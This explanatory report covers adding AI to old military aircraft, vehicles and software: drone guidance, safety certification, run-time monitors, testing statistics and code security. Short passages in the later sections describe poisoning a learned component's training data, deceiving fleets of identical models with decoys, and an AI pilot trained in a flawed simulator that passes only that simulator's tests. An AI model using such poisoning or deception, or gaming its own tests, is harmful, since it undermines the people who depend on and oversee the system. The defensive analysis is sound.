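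Many older helicopters and ground vehicles present a different engineering problem because their controls are mechanical. Engineers must add motors before a computer can turn a steering shaft or press a brake pedal, and they must leave the driver or pilot a way to overpower or disconnect those motors. The vehicle can then accept commands from a remote operator, a hand-written program or an AI model.

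Sikorsky and DARPA converted a Black Hawk helicopter to be "optionally piloted", meaning it can fly with or without a crew. In February 2022 it flew for about half an hour with nobody aboard. An army could use an old helicopter converted this way to carry supplies into a dangerous area without risking its pilots. But flying a planned route is a much easier test than landing among wires, dust and people.

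Driving can be harder to automate than flying, even though a vehicle can stop when its software cannot determine what to do. A truck's software has to distinguish tall grass from a ditch, using cameras that mud may cover. An army could start with convoys in which a person drives the first vehicle and the others follow, because the software would have far fewer decisions to make than in an old armoured vehicle crossing unfamiliar ground alone.

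### AI that helps to aim

A guidance kit for a drone adds a small processor that analyses the camera image. In a typical design, the operator selects a vehicle on the screen, and the software looks for the same pattern in each new image. If the vehicle drifts to the left of the picture, the software steers the drone left to bring the vehicle back to the centre. This tracking doesn't need the radio link, so the drone can complete its attack even if jamming cuts the link in the last few hundred metres.

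A gun turret can use a similar method. A remotely operated mount already has a camera and motors, so a kit can find a drone in the image, calculate where it will be when the bullet arrives and aim the gun. The soldier may still have to pull the trigger. Such a kit could make an old machine gun useful against small, fast targets, but even if it tracks the drone perfectly, the gun may miss unless the kit allows for recoil and any play in worn gears.

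In the war in Ukraine, AI guidance has been used in combat mostly on new weapons. By early 2025 Ukrainian forces were using Bumblebee drones, which can steer themselves in the final stage of an attack. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that these drones had completed more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring. Russia's Lancet attack drones use smuggled Western parts, including Nvidia processors, for autonomous targeting.

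These figures show that armies use AI guidance in combat and keep buying it, which is some evidence that it is useful, but they do not measure how much the AI contributes. The Bumblebee figure is a count of flights, not hits. Russia claims that 77.7 per cent of Lancets hit their targets, but that is a combatant's claim about its own weapon, and operators may choose easy targets.

An army could better judge a kit's benefit by recording the results of similar drones under the same jamming, with guidance switched on and off. Ruzic argues that Western forces should pay more attention to battlefield results, such as the cost of each target destroyed, and less to technical performance alone. This is sensible for retrofits, since a cheap kit that doubles an old weapon's hit rate might be worth more than a new weapon. But the results would have to include attacks on the wrong target, which a simple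 hit rate can hide.

### What a fair comparison would cost

A fair test of software that interprets sensor data need not be expensive, because it can use existing recordings and no aircraft has to fly. An air force could replay the same sonobuoy recordings, including some with no submarine, to two groups of crews, one with AI and one without. It would then compare how many submarines each group found, how long they took and how many false contacts they reported.

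Testing AI that flies costs more, because simulators leave out some conditions that matter. The Test Pilot School could alternate AI and human pilots on the same intercepts, with the same infrared pod and target, and publish both failures and successes. It would also need a sample much larger than 27 to measure rare failures. If an agent lost control once in 1,000 flights, a few dozen flights would probably not reveal it.

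The benefit has to justify the cost of the conversion. The Air Force's broader upgrade of 608 F-16s, which includes new radars and electronic warfare equipment, is worth almost $6.3 billion, according to Báo Mới's *Mỹ tìm 'não' mới để kéo dài tuổi thọ cho phi đội*. That is about $10 million per aircraft, and the new mission computer is a separate project. The Air Force might do more good by spending the money for AI hardware on spare parts that keep jets flying.

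AI can also help an old aircraft without being installed in it. In August 2025, pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s took directions from Starsage, an AI program doing the work of an air battle manager, who normally guides pilots from the ground. Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon's groundbreaking test* reports that Starsage confirmed enough aircraft were ready and described a group of five enemy aircraft, while a human manager monitored it. The test used simulated sensor data, and most of the claims come from the supplier, Raft AI. But if such advice proves reliable over an ordinary radio, some old jets may not need an onboard AI computer.

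## How can an AI component be shown to be safe in an old platform?

Before an armed force installs an AI component in an aircraft or vehicle, safety engineers have to show that the component's mistakes are unlikely to kill the crew or anyone nearby. Their methods were developed for metal parts and hand-written software, and they work poorly for components trained on data. The most promising approach so far is to assume that the component will sometimes fail and add a simpler safeguard to limit the damage.

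### From hazard to test plan

The main American method comes from the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), a standard for identifying, classifying and reducing hazards. Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › System Safety* shows that Revision E, with one later change, was still current in May 2025. A joint working group has been preparing Revision F, according to a 2023 briefing published by NDIA, an American defence industry association.

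Suppose an army fits an AI aiming kit to an old gun turret. Engineers first list the hazards, such as the turret swinging round while a soldier is standing beside it. They grade each hazard by severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and by probability, from improbable to frequent. The swinging turret is a catastrophic hazard because it could crush somebody. The engineers reduce the risk as far as they can, and a designated official decides whether to accept what remains.

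The probability of failure is hard to estimate for software. Engineers can measure how fast a motor wears out, but a faulty line of code gives the same wrong answer whenever it gets the same input. The standard's assessment is therefore based on how much control the software has over the hardware, as LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, points out.

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, sorts software into five categories by how much control it has. A kit that turns the turret by itself is "autonomous", the highest category. A kit that only draws a box around a target on the gunner's screen is "influential", the second-lowest, because the gunner still turns the turret.

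Engineers combine the category with the severity to get a criticality index from 1 to 5. For a catastrophic hazard, the kit that turns the turret scores 1, so engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. The kit that draws boxes scores 3, so they can skip the design and code analysis. If they don't finish the required work, they must assign the hazard a risk level that accounts for what was left undone, according to another NDIA briefing.

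For aircraft, engineers also use DO-178C, a civil aviation standard last updated in 2011. The levels A to E that the US Air Force applies to the F-16's computers come from this standard. At the stricter levels, engineers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and must account for any code that no requirement explains. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own.

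Airworthiness approval is a formal finding that an aircraft in a particular configuration is safe to fly. Each American military service makes that finding for its own aircraft. An AI kit wired to the flight controls changes the configuration, so the old approval no longer covers the modified aircraft.

### Where a learned component breaks the method

The software for a fuel gauge might have the requirement "warn the pilot when less than 500 kilograms remain", and an inspector can find the line of code that implements it. Engineers can't write such requirements for recognising a tank in a thermal image, because nobody can list the patterns of warm and cool pixels that count as a tank. They collect examples instead, and this training data takes the place of the requirements.

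Measuring how much of the code the tests have run does little to show that a neural network, the usual kind of learned component, is safe. A network repeats a few simple operations, mostly multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results, so processing one image runs nearly all of its code. An engineer could reach almost full coverage with a single picture of a tank and learn very little about how the network will process the next picture.

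Engineers also can't tell which tests to repeat after a network is retrained, whereas they can work this out if a programmer changes the fuel warning from 500 kilograms to 600. In the earlier example, a drone alert began to pick up ducks after retraining.

Between 2006 and 2008, NASA tested a neural network that adjusted an aircraft's controls during flight. Engineers compared performance with and without the network when the aircraft had structural problems or faulty control surfaces. The programme revealed unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions, according to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026). NASA's next project, which began in 2009, aimed for more intuitive designs that engineers could verify thoroughly.

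An armed force can avoid the worst of this by freezing the network before installation, so that it doesn't learn in service. The component then stays the same between updates, but the force still has no line-by-line requirements for it.

The Army's Aviation and Missile Command has been adapting its procedures. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) includes data capture and curation in the plan, which makes sense if data now takes the place of requirements.

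### A proven unit in a new rocket

Years of reliable service may be weak evidence that an old system, or a component borrowed from one, can be trusted in new conditions. Two failures from the 1990s show this, though neither involved AI.

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the failure to the unit that measured the rocket's attitude and movement. The unit's design, and especially its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

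Part of the software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, because this let the launch team restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

While it ran, the software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 4 never went fast enough to pass that limit in those 40 seconds. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as quickly, so the number exceeded the limit.

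The unit's computer detected the error and shut down, as its specification required. The backup had shut down a moment earlier for the same reason, since it ran the same software. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they thought physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small, but nobody checked that reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory. The project's partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the full simulations used a software stand-in for the unit. When investigators later ran the real software with the real trajectory, it failed as it had in flight.

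Installing a second AI computer that runs the same network protects the crew if a chip in the first burns out. It does not protect them from errors in the model, because both copies will misread the same image in the same way.

### A clock that lost a third of a second

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributed the failure to the way the battery's 1970s computer design handled time.

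The clock counted in tenths of a second, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth is an endless fraction in binary, as one third is in decimal, and the computer had only 24 bits in which to store it. It cut off the rest, and the error grew as follows:

- For each tenth of a second, the computer lost about 0.000000095 seconds.
- In 100 hours there are 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths.
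- The total error was therefore 3,600,000 × 0.000000095, or about 0.34 seconds. GAO's more exact figure is 0.3433.

The radar used the time and the Scud's speed to predict where the missile would appear next, and searched only that area. GAO calculated that after 100 hours the area had shifted by about 687 metres, which implies a missile speed of 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift would be nearer 575 metres. Both are far more than the shift of about 137 metres at which the Patriot lost its target, which took around 20 hours to develop.

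Patriot's designers had expected it to fight aircraft in Europe and to move after a few hours, so the error would have stayed small. In Saudi Arabia, it faced faster missiles and ran for longer.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the search area shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials knew that the shift grew in proportion to running time and that the system failed at 50 per cent, so they could have calculated the 20-hour limit. They did not, because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. On 21 February the Army warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

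An AI retrofit needs its limits of use written as numbers a crew can act on. For example, the visibility below which the crew should switch the system off is more useful than a note that it was "not tested in heavy rain". The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every hidden assumption the software makes about the values it will receive, and check it against the equipment's limits. For a learned component, engineers would have to list the camera, climate, types of target and enemy habits represented in the training data.

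### Three divided by n

If nobody can prove what a learned component will do, engineers can still test it many times and use simple statistics to estimate how much assurance the tests provide.

Suppose the component fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers look for the failure rate at which a run of *n* passes would be only 5 per cent likely:

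(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If a component completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is very close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 300 trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

Showing that a component fails less than once in a million hours takes about three million hours of testing without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that civil aviation uses a stricter standard for the worst failures, one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take three billion hours.

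Military fleets are far too small to accumulate three million flight hours in a practical time. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 250 hours a year, would take 120 years. The six F-16s in the VENOM programme would take 2,000 years at the same rate.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and that assumption is weakest in combat. If the hardest condition, say a snowstorm with heavy jamming, makes up one hour in every thousand, three million hours of trials would include only about 3,000 hours of it. That is enough to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 in that condition. Tests held entirely in a Californian desert would provide no evidence about it. An enemy who discovers the weakness will also make that condition common.

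Trials are also not always independent. For example, 1,000 frames from one video of one tank are nearly the same test repeated 1,000 times.

Testing can still support more modest claims, many of which are useful. An army might accept software that suggests targets to a gunner if it misses fewer than one vehicle in 1,000. Showing this takes about 3,000 independent examples without a miss. Engineers could gather these from recordings and deliberately collect extra examples with snow and jamming. They need another kind of evidence for software that could kill the crew by itself.

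### A monitor that takes over

When engineers estimate the risk of an accident, they often assume that software is certain to fail unless they have evidence otherwise, according to an NDIA briefing on fault analysis. With run-time assurance, engineers design for that failure by placing a simple, verified monitor between the complex component and the controls. They show that the monitor keeps the machine safe whatever the component does.

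Imagine an old army truck that an AI program is driving towards a wall at 20 metres a second. The brakes can slow it by 5 metres a second every second. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate, or 400 ÷ 10 = 40 metres. The monitor repeats these steps many times a second:

1. It measures the truck's speed and its distance from the wall.
2. It calculates the stopping distance and adds a small margin.
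3. If the wall is farther away than that, it passes on the AI's command unchanged.
4. If not, it ignores the AI and brakes.

The monitor has to act early. At 30 metres the truck has hit nothing, but it can no longer stop in time.

The monitor does not depend on how the AI works, which is its great attraction for an old platform. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when they change the component it supervises. They add that the monitor should increase confidence in a system, but that engineers still need some confidence in the main component.

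The guarantee depends on how accurately the monitor models the machine. If mud halves the truck's braking, it needs 80 metres to stop. The monitor will still brake only when the wall is about 40 metres away, and the truck will hit it at roughly 14 metres a second. Worn brakes on a forty-year-old vehicle could have the same effect, so engineers need to measure the actual vehicle rather than rely on its original manual.

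### How an F-16 avoids the ground

The best evidence for run-time assurance comes from a system without AI, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which supervises a human pilot. Flying a sound aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, often because the pilot has passed out or become disoriented. According to Air Force Magazine, the Air Force had already tried six warning systems without changing the accident rate. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and some systems gave so many premature warnings that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

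Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the system uses satellite and inertial navigation to find the aircraft's position on the map, and identifies the highest ground ahead. It continuously calculates the path the jet would follow if it began a recovery at that moment. When that path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

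Test pilots did not want to come closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so engineers set the system to act later, when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. By then, a conscious pilot will almost always have pulled up.

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn over Arizona. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

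Counts of such rescues differ, probably because they date from different years. A page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) lists 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the latest confirmed case in July 2020. AFRL's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, from the system's maker, Lockheed Martin, gives the highest count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014.

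These counts are better evidence than most figures for military software because each refers to a particular aircraft that was about to crash. However, they leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent. The laboratory forecasts that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such accidents, but a dozen rescues cannot confirm this. According to Air Combat Command, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, that supports a failure rate below about 0.18 per cent in conditions like those of the tests.

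A monitor can create new hazards, since pulling up to avoid a hill could put the jet in the path of another aircraft. The laboratory has therefore worked on combining Auto GCAS with a second system that prevents mid-air collisions and can choose from nine escape manoeuvres. But the monitor was trusted because it was simple, and each extra rule makes it more complex.

Newer designs intervene more gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called Guardrails, which was installed on the X-62A, the modified F-16 used in the AI dogfights. Guardrails blends the pilot's command with a safe one. The pilot has full control when the aircraft is far from any limit, and the safe command gains weight as the aircraft approaches one. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and area, and Guardrails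 kept the aircraft within them every time.

Fourteen passes alone could not rule out a failure rate as high as 19 per cent. The case for Guardrails rests more on a mathematical proof, which depends on an accurate model of the aircraft. Singletary and colleagues designed Guardrails to supervise AI as well as humans, but in these flights it supervised only a human.

### What no monitor can judge

A monitor needs a measurable quantity and a safe fallback action. For example, an aircraft's altitude can be measured, and if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulling up is nearly always the safer action.

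Decisions about the mission are harder to supervise. Existing monitors for self-driving vehicles mainly protect the vehicle, for instance from collisions, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). The paper's framework is meant to also catch commands that would leave a vehicle unable to finish its route or send it into a restricted area. A computer can still calculate these outcomes from a map and a budget.

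A monitor could block fire into a marked zone round a hospital, because it can compare coordinates. But the lawfulness of an attack can also depend on whether the men beside a truck are soldiers, farmers or soldiers trying to surrender, which a monitor could not determine because no sensor measures it. Software that tried to infer this from images would be another learned component, with the same problems as the one it was supposed to supervise.

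A weapon also has no fallback that is always safe, not even holding fire. People died at Dhahran because the Patriot did not fire, while in 2003 Patriot batteries fired on allied aircraft and killed aircrew.

### Simulators and silent trials

Simulation helps with the shortage of flying hours. A thousand computers running in real time could complete three million simulated hours in about four months. The 3/*n* rule would then give an upper bound on the failure rate in the simulator, but this is evidence about the real aircraft only if the simulator is accurate. In the early 1990s, GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* criticised defence programmes for testing against inaccurate models and for leaving out tests of the whole system.

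An inaccurate simulator is more dangerous when engineers use it to train a component as well as test it. If they train an AI pilot in a simulator where missiles turn too slowly, it will learn to escape slow-turning missiles and will pass when tested in the same simulator. They should test it in a simulator built by another team and include as much of the real equipment as they can. The Ariane investigators recommended using real equipment after seeing what tests with a software substitute had missed.

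Engineers can then try the component in shadow operation, where the AI receives live data from the old platform's sensors and records what it would have done, but has no connection to the controls. For example, a patrol aircraft's crew could hunt submarines as usual for a year while the software made its own list of contacts in the background. Analysts would later compare that list with the crew's. This gives realistic data at little risk, and it suits an old platform because the crew can keep working in its usual way.

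Testing an AI by running it alongside a pilot who stays in control works less well when the AI is meant to steer. If the AI would have turned left but the pilot turned right, the sensors record only what followed the right turn, so testers cannot tell whether the left turn would have ended badly.

Shadow operation also depends on recording equipment that crews trust. The Patriot had no internal recorder, and American commanders in the Gulf refused to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders could shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did attach them, and their recordings revealed the clock fault.

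### After each new model

Strictly, every retrained model is a new component, so the count of failure-free hours goes back to zero. A full test programme after every change is impossible for software like Aegis's radar model, which Lockheed Martin says it can update within hours.

A model's average score can rise even when an update makes it more dangerous in some conditions. Suppose an old model identifies 9,700 of 10,000 test images correctly, and a retrained one identifies 9,800. The retrained model is better overall, but it might have corrected 180 of the old mistakes while making 80 new ones. If those 80 images all show friendly vehicles in snow, the update could cause friendly-fire deaths that would not have happened with the old model.

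Engineers should therefore compare the old and new models image by image and set separate pass marks for the cases that matter most. They also need some test images that the development team never sees, like the hidden tests in DARPA's translation benchmark. Keeping the old weights on board would let a crew switch back to them if the new ones perform badly.

Run-time assurance makes updates easier to manage because the monitor stays the same. If the monitor rules out the worst accidents, engineers can focus their retesting on how well the new model does its job. They would need to recheck the monitor only if the update also changed the machine, for example by adding a heavier sensor that alters how the aircraft pulls out of a dive.

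Army engineers modernising old mortar fire-control software show how retesting could become routine. They moved a compulsory test of whether the software works with other Army systems, previously run by an outside agency, into their own planned test events. Arnold, Hardin and colleagues (2026) report in *Armaments Center's zero-defect culture embraces Agile and other modern software development approaches* that this cut risks, costs and delays, but they work for the centre they describe and give no figures. The paper does not mention AI. In-house tests are probably the only way to keep up with frequent updates, but the people who built the software may miss the same faults in testing that they missed in development.

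### Arguing the case

Engineers can bring all this evidence together in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's Ministry of Defence has long relied on safety cases. For the turret, the main claim might be that it will not injure a soldier outside the vehicle. The supporting argument could be that an open hatch cuts power to the turret's motor, that the AI cannot restore the power, and that the turret stops before anyone can climb out. Engineers can test each of these points, and none depends on the AI being right.

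That makes safety cases attractive for learned components, because engineers can argue from whatever evidence they have when the usual line-by-line evidence does not exist. It also makes them easy to abuse. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its recent safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports their conclusion.

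American guidance specific to AI is recent and fairly thin. The Pentagon issued a guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems on 27 February 2025, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which lists no newer guide to testing AI up to April 2026. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises the older standard, MIL-STD-882, for saying little about which specific measures suit which level of risk, and proposes borrowing from the car industry's safety standard. That might help with ordinary electronics, but an air force with 100 old jets can't collect the millions of hours of operation that a car maker can.

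The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board praised the completeness of Ariane 5's documents, and more paperwork would not have prevented the rocket's failure. The board wanted reviews to include outsiders and to "consider the substance of arguments, rather than check that verifications have been made". For an AI retrofit, that could mean paying a separate team to look for conditions in which the component fails, and giving the team the data and computer time to do so. The Pentagon, however, has been cutting its independent testing staff.

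## Does modernising with AI make old systems more secure?

AI can help remove security faults from old software, but the new code may contain faults of its own, and the upgrade often connects the old system to more networks and suppliers. Safety engineers ask how often a system will fail by accident, but security engineers have to assume that somebody is trying to make it fail. An enemy may need only a few seconds to trigger a fault that normal use would trigger once in a million hours. There is fairly strong evidence that safer programming languages help, but much less evidence that AI-written code is secure.

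### What a safer language removes

Much old software is written in C, which doesn't check that a program stays within the memory set aside for its data. If a program sets aside room for eight characters and twelve arrive, the last four may overwrite something else. An attacker can sometimes use such an error to take control of the program. In memory-safe languages such as Rust, the error either prevents the code from compiling or stops the program when it occurs.

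Supporters of these languages often say that memory errors cause about 70 per cent of serious flaws. Wallach cites Google's Chrome browser and Microsoft's Windows as examples. Google's figure comes from 912 serious bugs found in Chrome since 2015, and Microsoft's from the flaws it fixes in its products each year. Chrome and Windows are huge C and C++ programs that outside researchers examine constantly. Neither count covers weapons, so the share for a fighter's mission computer could be quite different.

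The figure does not apply to every old language either. COBOL programmers rarely handle memory directly, so translating a COBOL payment program into Java removes few memory errors. The Missile Defense Agency's request allows companies to convert Ada into modern C++, which could make memory errors more likely because C++, unlike Ada, does not normally check that a program stays inside its arrays.

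The best evidence that switching to memory-safe languages improves security comes from Google's Android phone software. Memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, as programmers wrote more of the software in these languages. Google attributes the fall mainly to the new code. It left much of the old code in place because that code had become safer as people found and fixed its bugs. Old military code may not have improved in the same way, since few outsiders have been able to examine it.

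Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of code by hand would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. At that rate, rewriting the F-16's six million lines would cost $6 billion, which explains the interest in automatic translation through programmes such as TRACTOR.

A cheaper option is to start with the parsers, the routines that read data from outside the system. Wallach says hand-written parsers are "arguably" the source of 80 per cent of published flaws in C and C++ programs. On an old missile, the parser might be the small part of the code that decodes radio messages. Engineers could rewrite that part in Rust, test it heavily with damaged messages and leave the rest alone.

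Translating a program into Rust can remove memory errors but leave other flaws in place. Wallach shows a short C program with a memory error in its password check. Google's Gemini model translated the program into Rust without the error, but the new version still contains the password in plain text, so anyone who obtains the code can read it.

Stopping a program when it detects an error can also cause trouble. Wallach links an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 to a Rust instruction that halts the program if an expected value is missing. Ariane 5's measuring unit also shut down when it detected an error. Halting is usually better than continuing with corrupted memory, but a weapon needs a way to recover and keep working.

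### AI that finds and repairs flaws

Engineers can also keep the old language and repair flaws in the code one at a time. In August 2025, DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and patch flaws in open-source C and Java programs without human help. The systems missed some of the flaws that the organisers had planted, but found 54 and patched 43 of those. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

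That costs much less than a specialist's time. But the contest's programs came with tools for running them automatically, which old military software often lacks, and many weapons use languages that were not in the contest. Models have improved since 2025, so today's systems would probably find more flaws, but the results do not show how many they would find in a forty-year-old radar program.

Engineers must also test and install a patch, which can take years, as it did with the Army's gun-mount update. If that update had fixed a security flaw, an enemy who learned of the flaw could have exploited it in mounts still without the update.

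### What AI-written code adds

AI can write insecure code as well as find it. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 language models 80 coding tasks and found a known type of flaw in 45 per cent of the results. Veracode sells tools for finding such flaws. It also chose tasks that have both a secure and an insecure solution, so the rate for ordinary code should be lower.

*Empowering Application Modernization with LLMs* (Ponnusamy, 2025) cites research suggesting that AI assistants can increase vulnerabilities by 10 per cent. That increase could be small if the original number was low. It is also a different measure from the 45 per cent failure rate, which covers selected tasks and does not show whether people would have done better. Neither figure measures the translation of military code.

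A translated program can also pass every test of equivalent behaviour and still be less secure than the original. Suppose an old payment program relies on its mainframe to keep out unauthorised users. Engineers move it to a web server, where it gives every authorised user the same answers as before. Unless someone has added an access check, it will give those answers to everyone else too. Testers therefore need to try requests that the system should refuse.

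Ponnusamy suggests having a person approve each stage of the work. He also asks the model to read its own code and write down the requirements, which he then compares with the original ones. He reports "good success" with this method but gives no error rates. The comparison would not reveal the missing check in the payment program unless the original requirements included access control.

### Leaks, suppliers and training data

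When programmers send old code to an AI model run by an outside company, the code leaves the military's control. The company might store it, or an intruder might steal it. An enemy could then search the code for flaws, perhaps with another AI model. The Pentagon has rules on which AI tools its programmers may use, partly for this reason.

Running the model on a computer with no outside connection prevents that leak. Ponnusamy built a tool that can work this way, using an open eight-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop. IBM makes the model and owns Red Hat, where Ponnusamy works, although he says he chose it because its training data was better documented. His method excludes COBOL. Small models also tend to translate less well, so a more private tool may produce code that needs more repair.

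Suppliers create another risk, because an intruder who changes a supplier's software may reach every customer that installs it. Bailey Bickley of the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect American defence contractors, described many of them as "under-resourced, privately-owned companies", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*. The agency offers small contractors free automated penetration testing, in which software looks for ways to break into their networks. The testing covers about 1,000 contractors. That should help, but a contractor with a secure office network can still deliver flawed software.

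Connecting old systems can remove the crude protection that comes from keeping them separate. An intruder who breaks into one of the Minuteman III missile's 60 or so separate data systems gets only part of the records. The AI agent that the Air Force wants would have access to all of these systems, so the Air Force would need to limit what each user can retrieve, or one stolen account could expose all the records.

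Learned components can also fail in ways that a code review won't reveal. If somebody corrupts the training data, the component may learn a false rule while its code remains correct. Suppose 100 of 100,000 training images have been altered. An inspector who checks 1,000 images at random has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing none of the altered ones. A record of where each image came from and who has changed it is therefore more useful than a spot check.

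An enemy may also try to deceive the sensors. Decoys and camouflage are older than AI and fool people too, but every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a deception that works against one vehicle may work against the whole fleet. A second type of sensor can help, since a decoy that looks like a tank in a camera image may not look like one on radar.

### The Army's new battlefield network

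The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) system shows how new software can create security problems for existing forces. It combines data from soldiers, sensors and vehicles so that commanders can see the battlefield and give orders. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes two competing software prototypes, one led by Anduril and one by Lockheed Martin. In one exercise, soldiers used Anduril's system to fire 26 missions with M777 howitzers, alongside crews using the older method.

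On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official responsible for authorising the Anduril prototype, wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their security clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. Chiulli warned that an enemy might gain lasting access undetected.

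The prototype also ran other companies' applications that had not passed an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code. Three more each had over 200 possible flaws still awaiting assessment, some of which may have been false alarms. ExecutiveGov reported that Chiulli complained of a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, replied that the memo was part of a process for finding and reducing vulnerabilities. Anduril said it had already dealt with the concerns and called the memo "an outdated snapshot". Palantir, another company on the project, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Even if that is true, it does not address the complaint about how the whole system controlled its users.

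The Army's reply is partly reasonable. A security review of a prototype should find problems, and it is much better to find them before a war. But neither the Army nor Anduril has published a second assessment with comparable figures.

There are some signs of improvement. By August 2026 the system had more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Joe Welch, an Army official in charge of modernising command systems, said that every application now goes through code scans and a risk assessment before use. In one recent test, monitoring software detected an application behaving strangely and isolated it. That suggests the Army can now see more of what happens on the system, although officials did not say whether anyone had tampered with the application.

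The Army also had to make security usable. An earlier version made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders persuaded the suppliers to let soldiers log in once and to run further checks in the background. Otherwise, soldiers might well have shared passwords or left tablets unlocked.

The flaws in Chiulli's memo came from weak access control, missing logs and unchecked applications. None depended on AI, and a memory-safe language would not have prevented most of them. Any upgrade that connects old equipment to new software in a hurry risks similar flaws. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* argues that the greater danger is "not moving fast enough". Yet GAO reports that, after an exercise in early 2026, a review of the system's vulnerabilities was still planned for future tests.

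### What official tests find

Other military systems have weaknesses like those in the Army's prototype. In 2018 GAO reported that testers routinely found cyber flaws that could endanger the missions of weapons under development, according to Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018). GAO blamed some of these flaws on poor password management and unencrypted communications. Translating the code into Rust would not fix either problem.

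GAO (2021) found that the Pentagon had increased its cyber testing. However, some of the contracts it reviewed had no security requirements when the Pentagon signed them, and officials later added only vague ones. This matters for AI upgrades because contractors have to deliver only what the contract requires. If it requires only translated code that behaves like the original, the buyer may have to pay separately for security.

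The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office independently assesses Pentagon weapons tests, gives more recent results. Six of the 12 systems assessed for survivability passed, four failed and two passed in part. Cyber weaknesses were the main reason for the poor results. Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems (30 per cent) had passed.

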